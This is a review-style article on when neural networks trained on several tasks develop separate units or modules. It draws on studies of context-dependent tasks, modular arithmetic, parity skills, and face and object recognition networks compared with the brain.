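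### Two conflicting tasks

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to a network with two tasks. The network had to classify images of a blurred spot by the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs indicated the context, and training interleaved the two contexts. The network had a single hidden layer of rectifier units, and the scale of its initial weights ranged from 0.01 (rich) to 3 (lazy).

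Networks learned the tasks in both regimes. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks tolerated more noise in the input. The rich networks' hidden activity also had fewer dimensions. Six principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, compared with nine in the lazy networks. Rich networks still performed at ceiling with only three of these components, while lazy networks needed eight.

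In the lazy networks, images with spots in similar places produced similar patterns of hidden activity, regardless of which position was relevant in the current context. The rich networks compressed differences in the irrelevant position, so the activity patterns for each context lay roughly along a line. The lines for the two contexts were at right angles.

Up to about 60 per cent of the hidden units in the rich networks responded in only one context, because of their weights $c_A$ and $c_B$ from the two context inputs. A unit's activity is $[w \cdot x + c_A]_+$ in the first context and $[w \cdot x + c_B]_+$ in the second. If $c_A$ is positive and $c_B$ is strongly negative, the unit is active in the first context and silent in the second. The second task then contributes nothing to the unit's gradient, so its image weights $w$ can specialize in the position that matters for the first task.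 Units that started with two strongly positive context weights tended to keep them and stay active in both contexts. The random signs of the initial weights therefore seem to determine which units specialize.

Flesch and colleagues tested the units' roles by switching them off. Removing the units that were active in both contexts did not harm performance, but removing all the task-specific units lowered accuracy to about 70 per cent, with errors only on images where the tasks disagreed. This is near the limit for any rule that ignores context. Such a rule can be right in both contexts when the tasks agree but in only one when they disagree, which gives 75 per cent overall if the tasks agree on half the images. Removing the units specific to one task impaired that task and not the other, a double dissociation. In the lazy networks, the effect of removing task-specific units did not differ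 substantially from that of removing the others.

When training penalized the squared weights, networks that started with large weights learned the same kind of code as those that started with small weights. This agrees with the efficient-coding theory, in which Dorrell and colleagues derive separate units for range-independent variables from penalties on weights and activity.

### Orthogonal directions and separate units

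Two tasks can use orthogonal directions in activity space without using separate units. In the invented example below, two networks each have two units and perform two yes-or-no tasks. Each cell gives the activities of unit 1 and unit 2.

| | Separate units | Shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, yes | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Task A, no | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Task B, yes | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Task B, no | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

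In the first network, changing the answer from no to yes moves the activity by $(2,0)$ for task A and by $(0,2)$ for task B. In the second, it moves the activity by $(2,2)$ for task A and by $(2,-2)$ for task B. Both pairs have a dot product of zero, so both networks use orthogonal directions. The second network can read task A's answer from $u_1 + u_2 - 4$ and task B's from $u_1 - u_2$, with a positive value meaning yes. Changing the answer to one task does not change the readout for the other.

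Ablating unit 1 (setting it to zero) in the first network makes the network answer no every time on task A but leaves task B unharmed. In the second network, the same ablation makes it answer no every time on both tasks. An experimenter could still harm only task A in the second network by removing the variation along $(1,1)$ from the combined activity of both units, but neither unit is specific to one task.

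Tasks that use separate units always have orthogonal directions, but tasks that share units often do too, so angles alone are weak evidence of functional specialization. For example, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions, while the fifth, the only one that required remembering options shown in sequence, used a nearly orthogonal set. This suggests that the fifth task interfered little with the others, but the angles don't show whether it had its own units.

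### The comparison with brains

Flesch and colleagues also gave a version of their task to 32 people, who saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant them. Success depended on branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. Participants had to work out these rules from rewards and penalties. Their accuracy rose from 64 per cent in the first test to 88 per cent in the final one, which took place in a brain scanner.

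The researchers then compared the activity patterns for every pair of trees to find which arrangement best explained the similarities. A grid that kept both features would match lazy networks, and two orthogonal lines would match rich ones. The orthogonal arrangement fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex. Participants with more orthogonal patterns in these regions also made choices that depended less on the irrelevant feature. In early visual cortex, similarity depended mainly on branch density, regardless of the task.

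One result fits the rich networks less well. In the frontal and parietal regions, 15 to 19 principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in activity, compared with 9 in early visual cortex, although two were enough for a reliable match to the orthogonal arrangement.

Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the scans can't distinguish separate neurons from orthogonal patterns over shared ones. Flesch and colleagues therefore reanalysed recordings of single neurons in two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. In one monkey, the orthogonal arrangement fitted best, and about 65 per cent of the responsive neurons were selective for the feature that mattered in one of the tasks, with a strong bias towards one task. In the other monkey, a single feature dominated. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for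 these monkeys because they had switched the colour and motion labels. The correction changes which feature dominated but not the geometry. The recordings come closer to showing specialized neurons than the scans do, but without ablation the evidence is correlational.

### The neural race

Rich learning can also favour sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed networks that are linear except for gates, which open or close paths depending on the input. The main example has $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output. Each task connects one kind of input to one kind of output, which gives $M^2$ tasks, and every task requires the same mapping. The network can solve them with a separate hidden path for each task, one hidden path for all of them, or several paths that are each shared by some of the tasks.

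Let $P$ be the number of tasks that use the same hidden path, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the strengths with which the outer and the hidden weights carry one component of the mapping. When the network trains on all $M^2$ tasks, these strengths grow at the rates

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_2B_1\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right], \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right],$$

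where $S$ is the strength of the correlation between input and output, $D$ is the variance of the input, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the error that remains. For $M = 10$, a path used by one task has a factor of 0.01 in both equations. A path used by all 100 tasks has factors of 0.1 and 1, so at equal strengths its outer weights learn ten times as fast and its hidden weights a hundred times as fast. The reason is simply that every task adds its gradient to the weights it uses. If one network contains both kinds of path, the shared path removes most of the error first and leaves the dedicated paths with little to learn.

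This advantage depends on how much of the structure the training data cover. In simulations, shared paths dominated reliably once training included about 40 per cent of the input-output combinations, and the networks then performed well on combinations left out of training. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed images, in one case with 10,000 possible tasks. The advantage also depends on the rich regime. When their initial weights were large, the networks learned their training tasks but formed a different random code for each kind of input and failed on new combinations.

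These tasks are unusually easy to share because they all require the same mapping, whereas the spot tasks used by Flesch and colleagues conflict. Suppose each position has a correlation of $c$ with the answer in its own context and none in the other. On average over both contexts, a path that is always open receives a correlation of $c/2$ with each position, and together these form a vector of length about $0.71c$. A path open in only one context receives $0.5c$. The shared path therefore learns faster at first, but it can learn only one rule for both contexts, and only paths that depend on the context can remove the remaining error. This may be why the rich networks had both task-specific units and units that applied a single compromise rule.

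The main limitation is that Saxe and colleagues chose the gates by hand. In a small test on the exclusive-or problem, which is the equality task with its answers reversed, suitable gates closely predicted how an ordinary rectifier network learned. But the theory doesn't specify how a network finds its gates.

### How the dimension of the input matters

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, varied the form of the network's input. The stimuli had seven binary features, three of which mattered for the tasks. In each of two contexts, the network learned between 1 and 20 random classifications. An everyday example of a context-dependent choice is a shopper who wants ripe bananas for today but greener ones for later in the week, so the right choice depends on both ripeness and context.

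In the low-dimensional version of the input, each variable had its own direction, so all the inputs lay in eight dimensions. In the high-dimensional version, each of the 256 combinations of features and context had its own dimension. Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on blends of the two. The hidden layer had 200 rectifier units, with no limit on its wiring.

When the input was low-dimensional, the network developed a separate group of units for each of the two contexts, regardless of how many tasks it learned. Johnston and Fusi call this explicit modularity. When the input was high-dimensional, learning few tasks led to unstructured mixing. Learning many tasks led the network to represent the two contexts in orthogonal subspaces but without separate groups of units, which they call implicit modularity.

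With low-dimensional input, a linear readout can't combine context and features correctly, which is the same problem that keeps pure units from solving the equality task. The hidden layer has to divide the stimuli into groups within which a linear rule works. Dividing them by context always works, while dividing them by some other feature may work for one task but rarely works for many. In Johnston and Fusi's simplified calculation for three relevant features, an average of $3 \times (2/3)^P$ of these alternatives work for all $P$ tasks, which is 2 for one task and about 0.05 for ten. With high-dimensional input, a linear readout can already solve every task, so the network doesn't need to divide the stimuli.

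For blended inputs, the outcome again depends on which part the network learns from faster. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on each part separately and found that modules began to disappear at about the blend where the high-dimensional part became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from that part, and modules then still formed in blends with more of it. Larger initial weights shifted the transition point but left the overall pattern similar. In these experiments, the regime influenced whether separate units formed, but the input mattered at least as much.

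Networks with low-dimensional input and modules learned a new context faster when it reused the rules of an old one. When the new context had unrelated rules, networks with unstructured codes tended to learn faster, although the results varied more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modules, because the networks with modules also had simpler input, which can speed up learning by itself. A revised version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), keeps this trade-off and extends the claim to complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent tasks as one example.

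Flesch and colleagues, and Johnston and Fusi, all gave their networks an unambiguous context signal. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* criticizes this practice because it leaves little chance to observe how a network might discover contexts by itself. The signal also switches units on and off in the gating mechanism, so separate units may be harder to form when the network has to infer the task.

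### Recent theory

Theoretical work since 2025 has mostly studied the two regimes separately from multitask learning. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies one task, judging whether two inputs are equal. In the rich regime, each hidden unit's weights from the two inputs become nearly parallel or antiparallel, which lets the unit compare the inputs. In the lazy regime, the weights stay much closer to random, and the number of different training symbols needed for high accuracy grows, at worst, with the square of the input dimension. This supports the view that rich learning builds units suited to the task, but a study of one task can't show whether training builds separate units for different tasks.

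*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) compares two ways of solving several tasks. A flat solution computes each task independently, while a hierarchical one computes a shared representation first and then adds a small function for each task. The paper assumes that learning favours low-degree functions, roughly those that combine few input variables at a time. Under this assumption, training on a single task does not favour the shared representation, but training on several tasks that depend on the same hidden variables can. The argument is about which solution is simplest and does not model how the weights change during training, but like the neural race, it implies that the more the tasks have in common, the more a network gains by computing the common part once.

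## Small networks given separable subtasks

Identifying an object and locating it are separable tasks, since most objects can appear in most places. Primate brains handle the two tasks along different pathways. Since the 1980s, researchers have used small networks to study whether a network trained on separable subtasks develops a separate part for each, and whether having such parts helps.

### What and where

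Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, trained networks to classify a shape and locate it in a grid at the same time. In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all the outputs. In others, one group of hidden units connected only to the outputs for shape, and the rest only to the outputs for location. The split networks developed more efficient internal representations, but only if both groups had enough computational resources.

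The advantage probably comes from avoiding interference. When a shape moves, the answer about location must change while the answer about shape stays the same, and the reverse is true when a different shape appears in the same place. A hidden unit that connects to both kinds of output can therefore receive conflicting error signals, whereas each hidden unit in a split network receives error signals from only one task.

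Splitting the units into groups can also hurt performance, because a group that is too small for its task can't use units from the other group. A shortage of units therefore made separation less useful here. Rueckl and colleagues imposed the split themselves, so their result shows when separation is useful but not whether training produces it.

### Goals that change over time

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) lists two conditions under which simulated evolution has produced modular networks: a cost for connections, and goals that vary in a modular way. Kashtan and Alon (2005) studied the changing goals. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks by random mutation and selection. One goal for the circuits was to compute

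$$(x \oplus y) \text{ AND } (z \oplus w),$$

where $x \oplus y$ is 1 if exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1. The other goal was the same except that it had OR in place of AND. When the goal alternated between the two, modular circuits evolved. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits solved it but were not modular.

Both goals require $x \oplus y$ and $z \oplus w$. A circuit that computes these in separate parts can switch goals by changing only the part that combines them, which takes only a few mutations. Under a fixed goal, a non-modular circuit that gives the right answers is as fit as a modular one, and there are probably many more non-modular circuits. The fixed goal contained the same separable subgoals as the changing ones, so separability alone did not produce modules.

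These modules were groups in the wiring, and random mutation is very different from gradient descent. Training on a mixture of tasks also falls between the two conditions, because the mixture stays fixed but successive examples can require different combinations of the same subtasks.

### Looking for modules with weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested networks trained by gradient descent. They asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when it has to perform one function twice. They first trained a network on the whole problem and froze its weights. For each function, they then learned a mask that multiplies every weight $w_i$ by a number $b_i$ that is either 0 or 1. The probability that $b_i = 1$ is $\sigma(l_i)$, a function that rises from 0 to 1 with $l_i$, and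 training the mask minimizes

$$L_{\text{function}}(b_1w_1, b_2w_2, \dots) + \alpha \sum_i l_i.$$

The second term pushes every $l_i$ down, so the mask should keep only weights that the function needs. Inverting the mask removes those weights, a form of ablation. The method masks weights rather than units because two functions can use the same unit through different weights. Separate weights are therefore weaker evidence of specialization than separate units.

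In one problem, the network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. In another, the network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Csordás and colleagues trained feedforward networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control their memory. All of them reached about 100 per cent accuracy before any weights were removed. The table lists accuracies in per cent after removal.

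| Weights removed | Feedforward: addition, or $a+b$ | Feedforward: multiplication, or $c+d$ | LSTM: addition, or $a+b$ | LSTM: multiplication, or $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Those for multiplication | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Those for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Removing the weights for multiplication ruined performance on both addition and multiplication, so the two operations were not cleanly separate. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains why the damage in the feedforward network was uneven. The operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which Csordás and colleagues took as evidence of some bias towards specialization.

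The two sums show a double dissociation even though they are the same function. Some of the dissociation is trivial, because the sums have different input and output units. But when the researchers inverted the masks only in the hidden layers, removing the weights for $a+b$ from the feedforward network still lowered its accuracy to 7 per cent on that sum and 62 per cent on the other. A double dissociation can therefore reflect where information enters and leaves a network, even when the network computes the same function for both tasks.

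The dissociation also depended on how the researchers masked the input and output layers. When they left these layers completely unmasked, accuracy stayed near 90 per cent on both sums, which suggests that the hidden layers contained backup routes.

Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights for one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same form. Using the masks, they then found almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. The network could therefore use one adder for both sums, but ordinary training had not led it to do so.

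They attribute this to the difficulty of learning to route information. To use one adder, the network must convert both pairs of numbers to the same form and send each answer to the right place, but the weights that move information also transform it. This may be why shared paths did not develop here, although they won the neural race described by Saxe and colleagues, who had set the gates by hand.

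Smaller networks shared more weights between addition and multiplication. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. After each task, the researchers froze the weights it used. They gave each new task a new first layer to undo the scrambling, so the network could have reused all its later layers. It shared less than 20 per cent of its weights until it ran out of spare capacity, and only then shared more. A shortage of weights thus favoured sharing, although learning tasks one after another differs from training on a mixture of them.

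Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and then learned masks on only some of the commands. Those commands contained enough information to work out all the rules, yet the masked networks did much worse on commands left out of mask training. Some weights had apparently learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. Later evidence is mixed. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) cites work in which language and vision models often did use separate subnetworks for the parts of a task.

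### When built-in modules specialize

A designer can build modules into a network if training doesn't reliably produce them. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) analyses when such modules learn the part of a task that generalizes. In a small version of its dataset, each item has three features, such as size, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or $-1$, and all eight combinations occur. The input also contains a label unique to each item, and the network must output both features and a label.

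The features are easy to generalize because they span only three dimensions. Three examples determine a linear rule if no two of them are exact opposites. The eight items form four opposite pairs, so 32 of the 56 possible sets of three examples (57 per cent) are sufficient. With four examples, 91 per cent of sets are sufficient. The labels don't generalize, so the network has to be trained on every item to learn its label.

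Jarvis and colleagues proved that a linear network with one shared hidden layer never learns to compute the features from the features alone, because the labels predict them too. For three features and one label per item, their equations imply that the trained network's output for feature $j$ is

$$\hat y_j = \tfrac{8}{9}s_j + \tfrac{1}{9}\ell_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the feature as given in the input and $\ell_j$ is the value of that feature that the network has associated with the item's label. With $n$ features, the label's share is $1/(2^n+1)$, which is less than 0.1 per cent for ten features. This is a strict standard for failure, since any dependence on the label counts.

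Separating only the outputs into two modules did not remove this dependence. The network met the standard only when one module's inputs and outputs were all features and the other's were all labels. An item's label is a combination of features, so some extreme combinations never occur, such as the label of a large item with a small size. The features and labels are therefore not range independent, which can favour mixing according to the theory of Dorrell and colleagues.

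The proof covers only linear networks, so Jarvis and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits. The networks had to identify each digit and the whole number, from 0 to 999. In a network with shared layers, the error on the separate digits could not fall fully until the error on the whole number had fallen. A network with two streams, each with half as many filters, avoided this problem. Only its output for the separate digits generalized well to new images. Jarvis and colleagues chose the split themselves, as Rueckl and colleagues had in their experiments.

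Built-in modules can also learn nonlinear functions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with modular layers learned tasks composed of several wave functions, and the modules learned the correct component functions up to scaling. When the modular part was only one layer deep, the fully connected layers after it sometimes learned part of the component functions instead.

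### Skills that depend on one another

The parts of a task can also build on each other. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each simple skill was to compute the parity of its own small set of bits, and extra control bits indicated which skills were required. If several were required, the answer was the parity of all their bits together. For sets $I_1$ and $I_2$ with no bits in common,

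$$p(I_1 \cup I_2) = p(I_1) \oplus p(I_2),$$

so a network that can do the simple skills has most of what it needs for the composite one.

With four simple skills of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill when training also included the simple ones, but none of 40 learned it within two billion examples when trained on it alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four simple parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a 4-bit one. They describe the task as fairly contrived and doubt that effects this strong are common in real data.

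To test whether unrelated skills use separate neurons, the researchers trained networks on two families of skills, each with three simple skills and their composite. The families used different bits, and no example required both. The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first composite skill and briefly retrained the network on that skill. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first composite skill, some of the second was often still recoverable. With the same tasks and architecture, the amount of overlap depended heavily on the random initial weights, and in some networks this procedure eliminated the second skill.

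Overlap was much less of a problem after additional training with the penalty

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron. This penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. It allowed the researchers to remove more neurons, and the second composite skill was no longer recoverable. But the additional training included only the first composite skill, so the result doesn't show that scarcity would separate two skills that a network has to keep.

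Michaud and colleagues also removed parts of the language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts estimated to matter least for Python. This suggests the model had no easily identifiable set of neurons that were unnecessary for Python, although retraining may have hidden some differences between the two methods.

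Independent skills can also be learned at different times. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes networks that learn parity skills in stages, the most frequent first, and suggests that this makes the skills behave almost as if they were decoupled. However, skills learned at different times can still share neurons.

Skills that share neurons may still use different directions in activity space. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that vision, language and recurrent networks without specialized units often had clear functional separation between subspaces (sets of these directions). Removing subspaces produced double dissociations between tasks. The overlap that Michaud and colleagues found is therefore evidence that skills don't use separate neurons, but it doesn't necessarily mean that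 their functions can't be separated.

### Which features of the tasks mattered

Whether two functions used separate weights depended more on whether they had separate inputs and outputs than on whether the functions differed. Networks learned separate weights for two identical sums when each had its own inputs and outputs, but shared many weights between addition and multiplication when both used the same inputs and outputs. Evolution favored modular wiring when it had to recombine common subtasks, but gradient descent did not reuse a function's weights merely because the function was repeated.

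The two families of parity skills show that using independent variables was not enough to give tasks separate neurons. This doesn't contradict the efficient-coding theory, which predicts separation only under pressure to keep activity and weights small. Michaud and colleagues initially trained their networks without an explicit penalty on either.

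## Vision networks trained on faces and objects

Face recognition and object recognition both involve assigning an image to a category, but they depend on different details. All faces have the same basic layout, so telling two people apart requires noticing small differences, while a chair and a teapot have very different shapes. The human brain has areas that respond mainly to faces, the best known being the fusiform face area. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such areas need built-in mechanisms or can result from general learning. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) addressed this question by training networks on both tasks without building in a division between them.

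### One network for both tasks

The networks used the VGG16 architecture, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer contains filters, small grids of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of activities with one unit per position, and all the units on a map share the filter's weights.

One network learned to identify people from photographs, a second learned to categorize objects, and a third learned both tasks. The third network used the same hidden layers for both tasks, and its architecture reserved no filters for either.

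The network trained on faces and the one trained on objects each did poorly on the other's task, so the features each had learned were not enough for that task. The joint network did about as well as the two separate ones, so it must have learned both kinds of feature. It could have done this by dividing its filters between the tasks or by learning a richer set of features that served both.

Joint training doesn't always work this well. Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *A tale of two lexica*, trained recurrent networks on spoken words. One network learned to map sound to articulation, another to map sound to meaning, and a third to do both. The first two did poorly on each other's task, as the face and object networks had, but the joint network's features were less useful than those of the specialized networks. A joint network might fall short because it has too few units or because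 training doesn't find a good way to use them.

### Removing filters

Dobs and colleagues used ablation to find out how the joint network combined the two tasks. Let $L_t$ be the network's loss on task $t$. The importance of filter $k$ for that task is the increase in loss when the filter is switched off:

$$I_{k,t} = L_t(\text{filter } k \text{ off}) - L_t(\text{all filters on}).$$

Computing this for every filter in a layer gives two rankings, one for faces and one for objects. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked filters for one task all at once and measured how much performance dropped on each task. If the tasks shared their most important filters, the top of both rankings would contain mostly the same filters, and removing them would harm performance on both tasks.

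Removing the filters that mattered most for faces mainly harmed face recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects mainly harmed object recognition. This double dissociation appeared in the later layers, while the early layers largely served both tasks. That is plausible, since edges and simple textures are useful for recognizing almost anything. The deep networks of Whittington and colleagues showed a similar pattern, mixing variables in early layers and separating them later.

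Switching off a filter removes a whole map of units, so this method can't detect specialization among units on the same map. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, each of the 256 filters has a map of 169 units, for a total of 43,264 units.

The theory of efficient coding doesn't readily explain why the tasks separated. Let $f$ be 1 for images of one particular person and 0 otherwise, and let $o$ be 1 for images of one kind of object and 0 otherwise. If each training image has only one label, $f$ and $o$ are never both 1, so

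$$(f+o)^2 = f^2 + o^2.$$

A unit that responds to both faces and objects has the same squared activity as two units that respond to one each. Separate face and object units are therefore more likely to result from interference during learning than from a reduction in squared activity. A unit that does not respond to objects can become sensitive to small differences between faces.

The two tasks used different images, so the experiment does not show how much of the separation comes from the tasks themselves. Csordás and colleagues had found separate weights for two identical sums that had separate inputs and outputs. A face and a chair produce very different activity even in a network without separate tasks, so the images alone could start to separate the tasks.

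### Food and other categories

Dobs and colleagues also tested other visual categories, including food, and found that these separated from general object recognition to varying degrees. Categories other than faces can therefore acquire their own filters, and training a network on two sets of labels doesn't produce a fixed amount of separation. The amount probably depends on how well one set of features can serve both tasks, but a handful of categories is too few to establish a general rule.

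Food was an informative comparison because neuroscientists knew of no well-established food area comparable to the face area. More recently, in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained a network to predict brain activity across the whole ventral visual stream, the pathway involved in recognizing what we see. They found that faces, bodies, text and food selectively activated the most voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scan measures, but found no evidence of voxels selective for the thousands of other concepts they examined. A network that separates food from other objects may therefore be more like the brain than it once seemed.

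### Face units without training

Some units respond selectively to faces even in untrained networks. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and tested it on images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of non-face object. They controlled the images for brightness, contrast, size and position. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other objects.

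That is only about 0.6 per cent of the layer, but more than would be expected by chance. The researchers used a threshold of $p < 0.001$ without correcting for the number of units, so about 43 units would pass even if none had a real preference. The share was about 0.5 per cent in the third and fourth layers and less than 0.05 per cent in the first two. A random network computes thousands of arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and some happen to give higher values for faces. Several layers seem to be necessary for this preference to appear.

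Baek and colleagues also tried to rule out simpler explanations. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept the texture of a face but not its arrangement. They still preferred faces when tested with four new sets of face images. Varying the spread of the random weights between 5 and 200 per cent of its usual value barely changed the number of face units. Other units preferred non-face objects, so this kind of selectivity was not unique to faces.

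Two later studies cast doubt on how stable these preferences are. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reports that 14.6 per cent of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet appeared selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, but their preferences did not carry over to a second set of images. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) reports the same problem in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. Under its strict test, face units had to respond more to faces than to objects, bodies, scenes and symbols in two further image sets with different backgrounds and colours. The weak preferences in untrained networks may therefore depend partly on which images researchers compare.

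Even if the units' preferences were stable, they would not show that the units had separate functions. Baek and colleagues found that the activity of face units in an untrained network was enough to detect faces. Like a probing result, this shows only that the activity contains information about faces. An untrained network has not learned any task that could depend on that information.

The ablation results of Dobs and colleagues are therefore consistent with the presence of face-selective units in untrained networks. But because such units exist before training, counting them is poor evidence that training on separate tasks has created specialization. Random preferences could still influence which units later specialize, as random context weights did in the small networks of Flesch and colleagues.

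### Category units without category labels

A stronger challenge comes from networks that learn a single task without any category labels. Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, using a method called Barlow Twins. The network receives two altered versions of each photograph and produces a list of numbers for each version. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across many photographs, between output $i$ for the first version and output $j$ for the second. Training minimizes

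$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term makes each output the same for both versions of a photograph, and the second discourages different outputs from carrying the same information. Together they lead the network to give different photographs different outputs. Prince and colleagues therefore call the method contrastive, although some researchers use that term more narrowly.

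This objective doesn't refer to faces. It also doesn't require any output to represent a recognizable category, because rotating the output space of a perfect solution gives another perfect solution. The preferences of individual units must therefore come from the interaction of the objective, the images and the architecture.

The researchers found selective units with a localizer, a standard procedure for finding category-selective areas in the brain. They showed the network images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and used statistical tests to find units that preferred one category. In the layer where 14.6 per cent of units had appeared selective without training, 35.7 per cent were selective after training. The trained units' preferences were also about twice as strong on average and carried over to new images. AlexNet developed similar units when the researchers trained it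 with another contrastive objective or trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories.

To test what the units did, Prince and colleagues froze the trained network and used labels to train a readout for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The training favoured a readout with few connections, although the results also held without this preference. The correct category was among the readout's five highest-ranked categories for 61.5 per cent of photographs. The researchers then set the activity of all the face-selective units in the network to zero, and did the same for each of the other groups.

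Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten ImageNet categories that depended on them most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same categories by 2.4 points. The other groups showed similar dissociations. The researchers chose the ten categories with one set of images and measured the damage with another, which prevents chance errors from inflating the result. But an average over the ten worst-affected categories is a poor guide to the damage to a typical category.

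Across all 1,000 categories, removing one group of units caused a pattern of damage almost unrelated to that caused by removing another (average correlation 0.02). The more a category activated a group in the intact network, the more its recognition suffered when that group was removed (average correlation $-0.57$). Removing the same number of random units produced no such relationship. In this network, a unit's selectivity was therefore a fairly good guide to its function.

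Removing a group of units did not always harm recognition of the categories the group was named after. ImageNet has no category for human faces, and removing the face units mostly harmed recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. Removing the word units harmed recognition of insects and padlocks. The groups therefore had different functions, but "recognizing faces" and "recognizing words" don't describe them very well. The face units may respond to visual features that faces share with dogs, and the word units to features that words share with insects.

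These results show that a network can develop groups of units with different functions without being trained on separate tasks. Separability could still matter, because a single objective can contain separable problems. Features that distinguish one dog from another do little to distinguish one kitchen from another, and a network that must tell all photographs apart needs both kinds of features. For language models, which also learn without task labels, the question is whether the content of web text is as separable as that of these photographs.

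### The same images with different labels

Labels can still influence what a network learns from its images. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) studied pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in an ordinary object such as a wall socket. They compared the joint face-and-object network of Dobs and colleagues with four other VGG16 networks. Three of the five networks were trained on both face and object images, but with different labels. The joint network distinguished individual people and kinds of object. A second distinguished kinds of object but treated all faces as one category, and a third distinguished individual people but treated all objects as one category.

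The researchers compared the networks with earlier recordings of magnetic brain activity from 22 people who had viewed 32 real faces, 32 objects that looked like faces and 32 matching ordinary objects. For each network and each moment in the recordings, they tested whether images that produced similar activity in the network also did so in the brain. The table lists the highest correlation for each network.

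| Training tasks | Face images | Object images | Highest correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorize objects | yes | yes | 0.13 |
| Categorize objects and detect faces | yes | yes | 0.13 |
| Categorize objects | no | yes | 0.14 |
| Identify people | yes | no | 0.08 |
| Identify people and detect objects | yes | yes | 0.07 |

Training on object categorization improved the match to the brain in this comparison. Gupta and Dobs had expected that adding face identification would also improve the overall match, but it did not. The effect of labels is especially clear in the last row. That network saw objects but did not have to tell them apart, and it matched the brain about as poorly as the network that saw only faces.

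Training on face identification had a narrower effect. Only the joint network relied on face-like features, such as apparent eyes, when it classified an object as a face. People also seem to use such features. In the brain recordings, responses to objects that looked like faces were most similar to responses to real faces about 165 milliseconds after the objects appeared, and most similar to responses to ordinary objects at about 255 milliseconds. The early similarity to faces contributed most to the joint network's match with the brain, but the shared variation was tiny, at most 0.0021.

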